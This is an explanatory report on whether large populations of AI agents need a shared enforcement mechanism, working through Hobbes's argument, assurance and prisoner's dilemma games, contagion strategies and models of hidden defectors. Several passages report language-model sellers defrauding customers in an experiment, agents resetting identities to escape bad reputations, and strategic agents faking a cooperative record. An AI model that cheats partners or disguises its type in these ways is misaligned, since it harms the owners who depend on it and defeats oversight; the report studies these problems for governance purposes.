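# Whether large populations of cooperative AI agents need a shared enforcement mechanism

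## The question and the argument behind it

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on its own over many steps for an owner, either a person or a company. When agents with different owners deal with one another, each owner controls only their own agent and has to trust the other side. Human societies support that trust with courts, police, licences and registries. These are all *shared enforcement mechanisms*, meaning arrangements common to a population that prevent or penalize breaking its rules. It is an open question in AI governance whether a large population of AI agents also needs one, even when nearly all of the agents are honest. Political philosophy has an older counterpart to this question.

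In a hypothetical market, 10,000 agents with many different owners sell one another small services, such as cleaning a data set or checking a contract. They all query one public database, which slows down for everybody if some agents exceed an agreed limit. One hundred of the agents (1%) cheat: they take payment and deliver worthless work, and they flood the database with queries whenever they can. The other 9,900 would never do either, but a buyer can't tell which kind of seller it has found. The 1% is a round number chosen for simplicity, not an estimate of any real population.

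Parts of such a market already exist. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) describe x402, a payment protocol launched in May 2025 that lets software agents buy data, computation and other digital resources. They note that an agent with no lasting tie to an accountable owner can build a good reputation, take the money this attracts, and return under a new identity. In experiments reported in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), language models played expert sellers and their customers. The sellers behaved dishonestly by default, and over repeated rounds they got away with widespread fraud because the customers looked mostly at prices.

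Making every agent loyal to its owner would not remove the problem. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that loyal agents can still conflict where their owners' interests diverge.

### Hobbes's argument

In *De Cive* (English edition 1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes started from the principle that people will distrust and dread each other unless fear of some coercive power restrains them. Some critics objected that this made everyone wicked. Hobbes denied this, saying that the wicked might be fewer than the righteous, "yet because we cannot distinguish them" even the most honest people have to suspect others, act before others do and defend themselves.

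In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes explained how a minority can lead everyone else to attack. Some people take pleasure in conquest and pursue it further than their own safety requires. Others "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds", but they would not survive for long by only defending themselves, so they attack first as well. Hobbes called the result war, by which he meant a known readiness to fight that lasts as long as nobody has assurance to the contrary, whether or not any fighting takes place. In that condition nobody farms, builds or ships goods, because nobody can count on keeping the proceeds.

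In chapter 17 of the same book, Hobbes wrote that if a great multitude could keep justice without a common power over them, then all mankind could do the same, and there would be no government and no need of one, "because there would be peace without subjection". He thought human beings plainly could not live this way. He allowed that bees and ants do, and gave six reasons why people cannot. One is that among those creatures the private good and the common good coincide, which is not true of agents working for rival owners. Even so, the supposition is more plausible for AI agents than for people, since developers train the agents' dispositions and might make nearly all of them honest. The remark in *De Cive* concerns such a population, one that is mostly but not entirely good.

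Applied to AI agents, the argument has five premises:

1. A large population contains some *defectors*, agents that break the common rules whenever they can, whatever the others do.
2. Other agents cannot tell defectors from honest agents before dealing with them. This condition is *indistinguishability*.
3. Being exploited costs so much that honest agents *guard*: they refuse to cooperate, or strike first, out of fear and not for gain.
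4. Widespread guarding destroys cooperation.
5. Only a shared enforcement mechanism can give honest agents the assurance they lack.

These premises imply that the population needs a shared enforcement mechanism. Hobbes drew a stronger conclusion, that people could create a common power only by giving all their strength to one man or one assembly. That is a *central authority*, one body that judges and sanctions for the whole population. The fifth premise does not require one, because everyone can share an arrangement that nobody is in charge of.

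A population "needs" shared enforcement if, without it, cooperation fails or falls far short of what the agents could otherwise achieve. Some cheating is not enough to show a need. If the 10,000 agents are paired at random, about 98% of the pairs will consist of two honest agents. Defectors can spoil only the remaining 2%, and cooperation in the other pairs is lost only if the honest agents guard instead of dealing. Nearly all the damage in Hobbes's argument therefore comes from honest agents' precautions, so an objector can answer it by showing that honest agents would keep dealing, even if cheats go unpunished.

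Hobbes's evidence for guarding was that countries at peace with their neighbours still garrison their frontiers, and that people in well-governed states lock their doors against fellow citizens and their chests against their servants. This supports the third premise better than the fourth, because people who lock their doors still trade with one another. Guarding comes in degrees, and a minor precaution, such as a small trial order before a large one, may leave most cooperation intact. The market experiment with language models casts some doubt on the third premise too, because customers readily entered the market once prices fell far enough, although sellers had a strong incentive to defraud them. Agents this trusting lose money to cheats but continue to trade.

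### Two games and their repetition

How much an agent should fear its partner depends on the possible gains and losses, which game theory describes with two standard tables. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose agents A and B exchange services, where cooperating means doing the work properly and defecting means sending worthless work. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's. The numbers are illustrative, but their ranking creates the dilemma.

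| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B cooperates, A gets 4 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. A gets more by defecting either way, and the same holds for B, so two players who care only about their own payoffs end with 3 each when they could have had 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) shows that ordinary exchange has this structure. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each would most like to have both. Trust doesn't change the outcome, because A would get more by defecting even if A were certain that B would cooperate.

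The *assurance game*, also called the stag hunt, changes a single number. Cheating a cooperative partner now brings 3 instead of 5.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The traditional story has two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. A now does best by cooperating if B cooperates and by defecting if B defects. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing only its own choice. A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to cooperate. If B cooperates with probability *q*, A earns 4*q* on average by cooperating and always earns 3 by defecting, so A does better on average by cooperating when *q* is above three quarters.

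In the market of 10,000 agents, 99% of possible partners are honest. If A could rely on all of them to cooperate, it would get 3.96 on average by cooperating and 3 by defecting. At these payoffs, one defector in a hundred is far too few to make A guard. The argument works only if A would lose much more from a single betrayal than the table allows, or if A doubts that the honest agents will cooperate, since they may be guarding against A.

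Philosophers disagree about which game best models Hobbes's state of nature. John Rawls and David Gauthier chose the prisoner's dilemma. Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, object that fear plays no role in that game, since everyone would attack even a neighbour they knew to be peaceful, whereas Hobbes's modest people attack because they are unsure of their neighbours' intentions. Michael Moehler defended the assurance game in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* (2009). An earlier article, *Why We Can’t All Just Get Along* (2002), combined the two games. It argued that people who enjoy dominating others act as if in a prisoner's dilemma, moderate people act as if in an assurance game, and conflict begins when the two types meet.

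The combined reading suits a population of mostly honest agents best, because it allows for two kinds of player. It does not by itself prove Hobbes right. Schaefer and Sohn point out that peace is an equilibrium of the assurance game, so the game gives no reason to think war is inevitable. They also note that players who can talk or move in turn have ways to reach the better outcome. More recent models of Hobbes, including their own, add each player's uncertainty about its partner's preferences, which the simple payoff tables leave out.

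Modeling the shared database requires a game with many players. In the *public goods game*, each player either keeps an endowment or gives it to a common pool, which is multiplied by some factor and divided equally among all players. With 10,000 players and a factor of 3, an agent that gives up one unit creates three units for the population and gets 0.0003 of a unit back. Similarly, an agent that holds back from an extra query gives something up for a benefit that all the agents share. Guarding works less well here than in trade, where an agent can decline to buy from a suspicious seller. An agent has to share the database with a suspicious user as long as both have access.

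The argument so far assumes that agents meet only once. In a *repeated game*, the same players meet over many rounds and can base each move on earlier ones. Game theorists usually assume some probability *p* that another round will follow, and call this probability the shadow of the future. Suppose B cooperates until A defects, and B then defects in every later round. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above, A earns 4/(1 − *p*) on average by always cooperating, and 5 + 3*p*/(1 − *p*) by always defecting. A does at least as well by cooperating when *p* is at least one half.

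The result depends on neither player knowing which round is the last. If both know that the game has exactly ten rounds, they have no reason to cooperate in the tenth, therefore none in the ninth, and so on back to the first. But when they don't know when the game will end, two self-interested agents can enforce cooperation between themselves without a third party, provided they expect to meet again and can recognise each other when they do.

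### Honest, strategic and defecting agents

An agent's *type* is what it is disposed to do, not its name or past conduct. An *honest agent* will not cheat for gain, even when unobserved, though it may protect itself against other agents. A *strategic agent* cooperates only when it gains more by cooperating than by defecting. Defectors, as defined in the first premise, cheat regardless.

A measure that works on one type of agent may do nothing to another. Raising the chance of a further meeting from 40% to 60% makes a strategic agent in the repeated game above cooperate instead of cheating. It doesn't change a defector's behaviour, and it changes an honest agent's behaviour only by giving that agent more confidence in its partners. Much of the economics of trust deals with strategic agents. The agent that Gatta and colleagues model, for instance, weighs the future income from a good reputation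 against the proceeds of stealing once and starting afresh. Measures that deter that agent may not deter the 100 defectors in the market.

Language models differ along roughly these lines. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of identical models played a public goods game in which each had 20 tokens and could not communicate. Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini cooperated in 96% to 100% of cases, but contributed only 10 to 12 of their tokens on average. DeepSeek cooperated in 64% of cases, and the paper classes it as a conditional cooperator. Grok cooperated in 16% of cases, and Qwen never did.

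Such rates describe how agents behave in one setting, which is uncertain evidence of whether they are honest or strategic. A strategic agent that expected to profit from a cooperative record would score as well as an honest one. Therefore, 99% of a population can be honest without any member being able to know it.

### What counts as enforcement

Chapter 18 of *Leviathan* lists the powers of Hobbes's sovereign, which include setting the rules of property and conduct, deciding disputes about law or fact, and punishing offenders. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) gives a comparable list for the platforms where agents meet, whose rules determine which actions agents may take, what information they can see, how the platform judges conflicts, and what happens after a violation.

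Detecting a violation and establishing which agent committed it also become prominent tasks when the agents are software. Unlike a human offender, who has one body and usually a legal name, a program can acquire a new account. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) observes that AI agents still lack the identification and registration systems that human markets rely on.

Enforcement thus breaks down into five functions, and a population can organise each of them centrally or disperse it among its members.

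| Function | Central form | Dispersed form |
|---|---|---|
| Making rules | A platform operator writes the terms of use | Agents adopt a common protocol or follow a custom |
| Identifying | One registry issues identities | Each agent keeps its own list of known partners |
| Detecting | One monitor watches all dealings | Victims and witnesses report what they saw |
| Judging | One court decides | Each agent examines the evidence for itself |
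| Sanctioning | One body seizes a deposit | Agents separately refuse to deal with the offender |

Real arrangements can combine features from different columns. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes a first layer of oversight in which automated overseers would monitor a market in real time, apply basic rules in code and flag signs of fraud. A market could centralise detection like this and still let each agent judge the flagged cases for itself, so whether a population needs shared enforcement is a separate question from whether it needs a central authority.

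Sanctions differ in how easily an offender can escape them. *Exclusion* means refusing to deal with a defector, and its force depends on how much the defector wanted to deal. If sellers stop trading with a defector, for example, it can still flood the database. An *involuntary fine* is a loss that an agent cannot avoid by declining to take part, such as forfeiting money it has already deposited.

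*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) applies to AI agents the distinction criminologists make between deterrence and prevention. *Deterrence* punishes a forbidden act afterwards, so that the expected penalty exceeds the gain. *Prevention* blocks the act before it takes effect. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent gains 1 unit by cheating a cooperative partner. If the enforcer proves 30% of offences, the fine has to exceed about 3.3 units to deter cheating. The paper gives 30% as roughly the share of non-domestic assaults in New South Wales that lead to legal action within 90 days.

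That calculation applies to strategic agents. A defector, by definition, does not respond to penalties, so a fine can only reduce the resources it has for cheating. Prevention works on every type of agent, but only against acts that a rule can specify in advance. For example, a program can enforce a limit of 1,000 queries, but it will have more trouble recognising a bad legal opinion.

A court with power over every agent in the market clearly fits the definition of a shared enforcement mechanism. It judges centrally, works by deterrence, and usually depends on injured parties to detect violations.

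A shared blocklist, on which agents post the names of those that cheated them, also qualifies, even if no one runs it and each reader decides how to interpret an entry. Its penalty is exclusion, so it qualifies only if being listed hurts an agent. If a listed agent can return the next day under a new name and lose nothing, the list neither prevents cheating nor penalizes it. The third case, software that refuses invalid actions, qualifies because it makes certain violations impossible for everyone, even though it involves no judge and no punishment. One company's server can do the checking, or every participant can check a common record for itself.

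Some familiar safeguards are not shared enforcement mechanisms. A filter that an owner places around its own agent is not common to the population, and the owner can switch it off. An agent that remembers who cheated it and avoids that partner from then on protects only itself. If private safeguards like these were enough to keep the 9,900 honest agents dealing with one another, the fifth premise would be false.

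## Single dealings with strangers who may be defectors

An agent that meets each partner only once gains nothing by remembering who cheated it. It has to choose between cooperating and guarding before it knows whether its partner is a defector. According to the third premise, honest agents will guard, and according to the fourth, their guarding destroys cooperation. Both premises can largely be tested with simple arithmetic.

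### When an honest agent stops cooperating

The table below gives illustrative payoffs for an honest agent. A hostile partner can be a defector or another honest agent that strikes first out of fear.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | −*L* |
| **Agent guards** | 2 | 1 |

*L* is what the agent loses by cooperating with a hostile partner. If the chance of meeting one is *p*, the agent earns 3(1 − *p*) − *Lp* on average by cooperating and 2(1 − *p*) + *p* by guarding. Cooperating is at least as good as guarding when

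*p* ≤ 1/(2 + *L*).

This value is the agent's *cooperation limit*, the largest share of hostile partners at which it will still cooperate. If *L* is 8, the limit is 10%, so an honest agent cooperates despite the 1% of defectors, and the third premise fails. If *L* is 198, the limit is 0.5%, and the same 1% makes every honest agent guard, even one that trusts all the other honest agents completely. Honest agents switch from cooperating to guarding at *L* = 98, where the limit is 1%.

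Philosophers tend to choose milder payoffs for Hobbes's state of nature. In a worked example in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, a person who cooperates gets 4 from a cooperative neighbour and −2 from an aggressive one, while a person who attacks gets 3 and 0 respectively. With these payoffs, cooperating does at least as well on average as attacking if no more than a third of the neighbours are aggressive.

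A loss of 98 matters because it is 98 times the one unit that an agent gains by trusting a cooperative partner instead of guarding. A reselling agent that pays a dollar in advance for the chance of an extra cent faces roughly that ratio of loss to gain. So does an agent that gives a contractor access to its owner's accounts to save a few minutes. An agent that pays a small fee for a useful data set risks much less relative to what it could gain. The third premise is therefore true of some dealings in the market of 10,000 agents and false of others, although the defectors are equally well hidden in all of them.

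### How fear spreads

Honest agents have different amounts at stake, so they will not all accept the same share of hostile partners before they start guarding against them. An agent that would accept 1% may not accept 3%, and if it guards by striking first, it adds to the number of dangerous partners that the next agent has to fear.

Suppose that 1% of the agents are defectors and that the honest agents' limits range evenly from 0 to 50%. Honest agents with limits below 1% guard at once. They make up 2% of the honest agents and, together with the defectors, bring the hostile share of the population to about 3%. Honest agents with limits below 3% then guard too, which raises the hostile share to about 7%. The share continues to rise to about 15%, 30% and then 60%, which is above every honest agent's limit, so they all guard. The agents don't need to go through these steps, since each can work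 out in advance what the others will do.

If the limits instead range from 5% to 55%, the average agent is only slightly more tolerant than before, but even the most fearful accepts up to 5% of its partners being hostile. Nobody reacts to the defectors, so the hostile share stays at 1%. The small group of agents with limits close to zero drove the first population to universal guarding.

A false rumour could still destroy cooperation in the second population, even though the real defectors would have left it intact. If its agents came to believe that 10% of their partners were hostile, those with limits below 10% would guard, raising the true share to about 11%. The share would then keep climbing until everyone guarded. With these numbers, the tipping point is about 9%.

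Both calculations assume that a frightened agent attacks, as Hobbes had in mind. In a market, a frightened agent would more often refuse to deal, which does much less harm to the other side. Suppose that a cooperating agent whose partner refuses gets 1, the same as if it had guarded, and loses *L* only to defectors. With limits from 0 to 50%, the most fearful 2% of honest agents withdraw, as before. This raises the defectors' share of the agents still dealing only from 1% to 1.02%, so almost no others withdraw, and about 98% of the honest agents keep cooperating.

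So the fourth premise is much stronger for pre-emptive attack than for refusal. Some of the ways AI agents might guard themselves would count as attack. If an agent rushes to send its queries first because it fears that others will overload the shared database, it slows the database for everyone and gives the others the same reason to rush.

### Moderates and dominators

Philosophers and economists who have studied this reasoning disagree about how many hostile people it takes to start a war. In *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, Eggers (2011) attributes the usual terms to the philosopher Gregory Kavka. *Dominators* are people who, in Hobbes's account, take pleasure in conquest, and *moderates* are everyone else. In this report's terms, dominators are defectors, and moderates are honest agents that may guard.

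Kavka's 1983 article and 1986 book treated the state of nature as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Schaefer and Sohn object that this gives all the players the same preferences, so the model can't be used to ask how small a minority of dominators would be enough. Kavka also doubted that striking first is always rational. According to the article defending the assurance game, his reason was that an attacker marks herself as especially dangerous and invites violence from those she attacks. This risk should make moderates slower to strike, but it is a weaker deterrent among agents that can hide their identities.

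In *Hobbes's State of Nature* (2015), Hun Chung used Bayesian game theory, in which players assign probabilities to one another's types, to show that universal conflict can break out even when most people would strictly prefer to cooperate. The model has two types, moderates and dominators. According to Schaefer and Sohn, war is its only equilibrium if dominators make up a substantial share of the population, or if people place an arbitrarily high value on their own lives. The second condition resembles letting *L* grow without bound in the formula above. The limit 1/(2 + *L*) then falls towards zero, and any nonzero share of dominators eventually exceeds it.

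Schaefer and Sohn reply that nobody places an unlimited value on survival. Hobbes himself wrote that great pain can lead people to count death among the goods. A person who valued survival without limit would also refuse every generous act that carried the slightest risk. If the value is high but finite, Chung's model requires a share of dominators that is small but not vanishingly small. The reply also applies to AI agents, since many of them could lose no more than the money their owners let them spend.

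Vanderschraaf (2006), in *War or peace?*, dropped the assumption that people know one another's preferences or can rely on one another to reason well. Individuals in the model meet repeatedly and change their behaviour as they learn what benefits them. Some versions of the model end in peace and others in war, depending on the starting conditions. Even a small percentage of dominators is liable to cause war, because moderates gradually imitate them. Vanderschraaf concluded that Hobbesian war is inevitable "in most realistic circumstances".

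Schaefer and Sohn interpret the result as holding for any share of dominators above zero, but they note that it comes from computer simulation, not proof. It also depends on moderates learning from bad experiences, which agents might not do if their developers had fixed their dispositions in training.

### The trust-unravelling model

Schaefer and Sohn built their own model to show that a tiny minority is enough without simulation or an unlimited fear of death. Strangers meet in pairs and choose once whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $2 each. If both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the cooperator gets nothing.

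The players also care about the difference between their two shares. A number α measures how much a player dislikes inequality, and people with a negative α enjoy being ahead. Someone who takes $3 from a cooperator values the result at 3 − 3α, because the gap between the players is $3. Cooperating is worth 2, so anyone with an α below one third defects even against a certain cooperator. Everyone else would rather cooperate, provided that the partner is likely enough to do the same. From the payoffs, the probability that such a player requires is

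1/2 + 1/(6α).

At α = 1 the player requires a probability of two thirds. At α = 1/3 it requires complete certainty.

Schaefer and Sohn give an example in which α is spread evenly from 0.2 to 1. The one sixth of players with an α below one third always defect, so at most 83% can cooperate. That is too few for players with an α below 0.5, so they defect too, leaving 62.5%. Even the most tolerant player needs 66.7% to cooperate, so nobody does. As long as α is spread evenly up to 1, the same thing happens however few unconditional defectors there are. Unconditional defectors need not be dominators, since some of them dislike inequality but not enough to give up an extra dollar.

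The model also isolates the effect of hidden types. If 1% of the players were unconditional defectors and everyone could see who they were, the other players could cooperate with one another, and about 98% of random pairs would do so. If types are hidden, no pairs would. Of these models, this one gives the clearest support to Hobbes's remark about being unable to distinguish the wicked from the righteous.

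However, the result depends heavily on players whose α is just above one third. They are willing to cooperate, but only if they are nearly certain the other player will too, like the agents with limits close to zero in the earlier illustration. Schaefer and Sohn acknowledge that with other distributions of α, the unravelling can stop partway, leaving some of the population cooperating. They say complete collapse requires, roughly, that the population is not too altruistic. A population of AI agents could be too altruistic for complete collapse if developers train most of them to value cooperation.

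### What a cascade needs

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) gives a more precise condition. It models two states that decide simultaneously whether to acquire new weapons. Each state has its own cost of arming, *c*, which the other doesn't know. A state that stays unarmed while the other arms loses *d*, which is larger than any state's cost of arming. A state that arms alone gains a small amount, μ. A state whose cost is below μ therefore arms whatever the other does. Any other state does best if neither arms.

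The outcome depends on what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. Let *F*(*c*) be the share of possible types whose cost of arming is no higher than *c*. The condition is that *F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c* at every cost level. This means that if a state expects every type with a lower cost than its own to arm, its expected loss from staying unarmed is at least as large as its cost of arming. If the condition holds, the prospect of low-cost types arming leads types with slightly higher costs to arm, and so on up the range, so both states arm with certainty, no matter how rare the truly aggressive states are. If the condition fails at some cost level and μ is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some states stay unarmed.

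An even spread of costs satisfies the condition. The condition fails when states with low costs are rare enough that those with higher costs have little to fear from them. It also fails when nearly all states have almost the same cost. Baliga and Sjöström compare their model with an earlier one by Andrew Kydd, which has only two kinds of state, greedy and security-seeking. If greedy states are rare enough in Kydd's model, the others have no reason to arm, and no contagion begins.

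Many AI agents may be copies of a few models. Copies with similar instructions and stakes would tend to have similar limits, so they would mostly start guarding together or not at all. If nearly all the honest agents had a limit of about 10%, then 1% of defectors would not start a cascade. But if they all had a limit of 0.5%, the same 1% would make them all guard at once. It is uncertain how similar the limits would be in practice, because owners give the same model very different tasks.

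### Stakes, beliefs and talk

The main objection to Hobbes follows from these results: being unable to tell defectors from honest agents is not enough to produce the guarding his argument needs. In every version of the market above, 1% of the population are defectors and agents cannot tell who they are, yet some versions end with everyone guarding and others with almost nobody guarding. The stakes also have to be high, or enough agents have to believe that others will guard.

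*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of economic models of conflict, quotes the same passage from *De Cive* and calls the resulting cascade the Hobbesian trap. It attributes the trap to hidden types combined with a first-strike advantage, meaning that whoever attacks first is more likely to win. Without that advantage, a peaceful player has no reason to attack just because its opponent might.

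In many dealings between AI agents, neither side gains by striking first. A buyer, for example, gains nothing by sabotaging a seller it suspects. A first-strike advantage is more plausible where agents compete for something scarce. Eggers argues that such competition starts the fear in *Leviathan*, because people want goods they cannot share, and that dominators are only an additional reason for striking first. On this reading, the 10,000 agents have more cause to fear one another over the database's limited capacity than over services that any seller can supply again.

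What agents believe about each other's beliefs also matters. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* points out that a peaceful player may not be able to rule out that its opponent thinks it is very hostile. Two honest agents could then guard against each other even though each is fairly confident that the other is honest. Schaefer and Sohn's unravelling also relies on every player knowing that the others reason correctly, and on the others knowing this.

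If beliefs are part of the problem, communication might help. Baliga and Sjöström showed in their paper on arms races that unenforced messages can work, even though every type would like its partner to disarm and so has a reason to promise peace. In their model, each state calls itself a dove or a hawk before deciding whether to arm. The most aggressive states say "dove" because this makes the other side least likely to arm. The most peaceful states also say "dove", and they stay unarmed if the other side says the same.

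States with intermediate costs say "hawk" because they care most about matching what the other side does, and this message lets them do so. If both states say "hawk", neither arms; if one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both arm. A peaceful state facing a self-declared dove therefore knows it isn't facing an intermediate state, and is at risk only from the most aggressive states. If those are rare enough, the probability of an arms race falls from one to almost zero.

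This is a serious difficulty for the fifth premise, since here a convention about messages achieves what Hobbes thought only a common power could. But there is always also an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages, so the agents need a shared expectation about how to read them. Baliga and Sjöström add in their survey that talk cannot bring peace if all the peaceful players have low costs of attacking, and that in general the trap is unavoidable without a binding treaty. Talk also does not stop the aggressive states from exploiting those that believe them.

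### Agents that never guard

The models above concern people and states that protect themselves when they are afraid. A developer could instead train an agent to cooperate with strangers and never guard against them. In their survey, Baliga and Sjöström call players who stay peaceful whatever they expect from the other side *dominant strategy doves*. In their version of the Hobbesian trap, the cascade reaches everyone partly because the population contains no doves to stop it.

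Adding agents who never guard to the first illustration shows how many are needed to stop a cascade. Suppose that 1% of the population are defectors, some honest agents never guard, and the limits of the other honest agents range evenly from 0 to 50%. If 30% of the population never guards, all the other honest agents still end up guarding. If 60% never guards, the cascade stops when about 4.5% of the population is hostile, including the defectors. With these numbers, the cascade stops early only if about half the population or more never guards. If no honest agent ever guards, the defectors are the only hostile agents and no cascade can begin.

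Such a population keeps cooperating, but its honest agents lose something to defectors. With the payoffs in the table and 1% defectors, an honest agent that never guards has an average payoff of 2.97 − 0.01*L*. If *L* is 8, that is 2.89, compared with 3 in a population without defectors and 1 in a population where everyone guards. The loss is small, so an enforcer would add little.

Higher stakes change this. If *L* is 150, honest agents that never guard earn 1.47 on average, compared with 1 if everyone guards. But an owner who makes their own agent guard while the others trust gets 1.99. Guarding is also the owner's better choice if the others guard, because a trusting agent would be exploited. Whenever *L* lies between 98 and 197, the owners are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has a reason to make their agent guard, but their agents earn only 1 each if they all do so. In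 that range, training agents not to guard can prevent a Hobbesian collapse only if something keeps the owners from changing them.

Trusting agents also make cheating more profitable. In a single dealing, a strategic agent that gains by cheating has no future business to lose, so it will behave like a defector. Owners may deploy more such agents once they notice how many partners never protect themselves. At *L* = 150, even with only the original 1% of defectors, the honest agents lose about half of the 3 units that a dealing between them is worth. By the standard set at the beginning, this population needs shared enforcement even though none of its honest members is afraid. Its losses come directly from the defectors, and an enforcer that could stop those hundred agents from cheating would prevent nearly all of the losses.

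## Repeated dealings in a large anonymous population

The threats that keep two repeat partners cooperating work only if the partners can recognise each other. If a seller in the market of 10,000 agents changes its account name after every sale, customers it cheated can't recognise it and so can't single it out for punishment. Repetition can still deter cheating among anonymous agents, but only if victims punish everyone.

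### The contagion strategy

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, and Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, showed how punishing defection could sustain cooperation. In each round, players form random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. They see what their partner does but not who it is, and they learn nothing about the other pairs. All players follow a contagion strategy, which means they cooperate until a partner defects and then defect against every later partner.

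Camera and Gioffré (2014) show in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria* that under this rule a single defection eventually makes the whole population defect. The number of defecting agents can at most double each round, because each of them meets only one partner. In a population of 500, a single defection spreads to more than half the agents in about nine rounds. In a population of 10,000, this takes about thirteen rounds, so making the population twenty times as large delays the spread by only about four rounds.

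An agent thinking of cheating has to weigh its early gains against the collapse that follows. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, it earns 5 instead of 4 from each partner that still cooperates, and 3 instead of 4 once its partners all defect. Permanent defection earns no more than cooperation if the chance of another round is at least about 92% among 500 agents, or about 95% among 10,000. If the chance is that high, no strategic agent starts the contagion, so everyone cooperates and the threat is never carried out. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of this literature, gives the general result that the patience required grows only with the logarithm of the population.

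The rule can fail because a patient victim might prefer to keep cooperating to slow the contagion. Ellison solved this by making the punishment milder. From time to time, all players see a random signal to start cooperating again. If the signal comes often enough that an agent is only just deterred from cheating first, a victim has no reason to hold back from defecting. The restarts also limit the damage from mistakes, so cooperation survives occasional accidental defections.

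A convention like this would count as a shared enforcement mechanism, because the whole population follows it and it penalizes cheating. It would also take very little to run, since no agent has to identify, judge or remember an offender.

### A single permanent defector

The threat of contagion protects cooperation only as long as nobody defects. An agent that defects regardless of this threat starts the contagion in the first round. Restarting cooperation doesn't help, because that agent cheats its next partner as soon as the others resume cooperating.

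Ellison recognized that contagious strategies would not support cooperation if "one player were 'crazy' and always played *D*" (defection). He added that in large populations the assumption that all players are rational and know one another's strategies may be both very important to the conclusions and "fairly implausible". His result about mistakes doesn't cover a permanent defector, who makes the same "error" every round. Wolitzky points out that the result concerns errors that are independent from one round to the next, and that it requires them to be very rare relative to the size of the population.

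A large population very likely includes at least one defector. If each agent has an independent 1% chance of being one, the probability that 500 agents include none is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. For 10,000 agents, it is effectively zero.

People find it hard to sustain cooperation through the contagion strategy, even without built-in defectors. Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, cite an earlier experiment by Duffy and Ochs in which a cooperative norm emerged among fixed pairs but not among anonymous, randomly matched players. In Duffy and Xie's own experiment, some members of each population were robots programmed to follow the contagion strategy, and the human subjects knew how many. Cooperation fell significantly as humans replaced robots. They attribute this to the subjects' uncertainty about what other humans would do. Developers of AI agents could remove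 some of that uncertainty by publishing the rule their agents follow, but this would not stop a defector.

### Why one more defector goes unnoticed

A more forgiving rule would have agents tolerate the number of defectors they expect, say about 100, and retaliate only when the number rises. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that no rule of this kind, however elaborate, can keep strategic agents cooperating in a large enough population.

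In the model, *N* players repeat the same game, and each player is either rational or bad. Rational players correspond to strategic agents. Bad players take the same action in every round and correspond to defectors. A player's payoff in each round is between 0 and 1 and depends on its own action and on how many others choose each action, but not on who those others are. Players don't know one another's types, but they know the probability of each possible number of defectors.

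The theorem requires this distribution to be *smooth*, which roughly means that having *n* defectors is about as likely as having *n* + 1. Suppose each of the 10,000 agents in the market independently has a 1% chance of being a defector. The expected number of defectors is then 100, and having 101 is 99% as likely as having 100.

A strategic agent that decides to defect in every round makes the population look exactly as if it contained one more defector. Sugaya and Wolitzky measure how far this shifts the probabilities. They take the distribution of the number of permanently defecting agents when a strategic agent keeps to its usual strategy, and compare it with the distribution when that agent always defects. The largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of outcomes is the *detectability* of the switch, Δ. When the agents' types are independent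 and the expected number of defectors *m* is fairly large but still a small share of the population,

Δ ≈ 1/√(2π*m*).

When 100 defectors are expected, Δ is about 0.04. An observer who starts with even odds that a particular agent has switched, and then learns exactly how many agents are permanently defecting, would be right at most 52% of the time in guessing whether that agent had switched. When only one defector is expected, Δ is about 1/*e*, or 0.37.

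The forgiving rule fails because a single agent's defection is unlikely to trigger the collapse. Suppose that everyone can see the total number of defections in each round, and that strategic agents cooperate unless more than 120 agents defect, in which case they all defect forever. An agent that joins the defectors causes the collapse only if exactly 120 others are already defecting, which has a probability of about 0.5%. In about 98% of cases, fewer than 120 others are defecting, so the agent gains at least one unit in every round and goes unpunished. Lowering the threshold to 100 raises the chance of causing the collapse to about 4%, the highest possible, but the population would then collapse by chance nearly half the time.

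The general proof combines two facts about payoffs:

1. In equilibrium, a strategic agent can't gain by switching to permanent defection. If it switched, it would earn what a real defector earns in a population with one more defector. Since that extra defector shifts the probabilities by at most Δ, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the agent's equilibrium payoff is at most Δ below that of a real defector.
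2. Whenever one agent cooperates and another defects, the defecting agent earns more by at least some fixed amount *c*. Sugaya and Wolitzky call an action with this property *pairwise dominant*. If strategic agents cooperate in a fraction *f* of rounds, their payoff is therefore at least *cf* below that of a real defector.

The payoff gap is thus at least *cf* and at most Δ, so *f* can't exceed Δ/*c*. Pei (2023) states the bound in this form in *Lecture 17*. Sugaya and Wolitzky's version is slightly looser because it allows for the chance that there are no defectors. Later rounds count for less in *f* if the agents care less about them.

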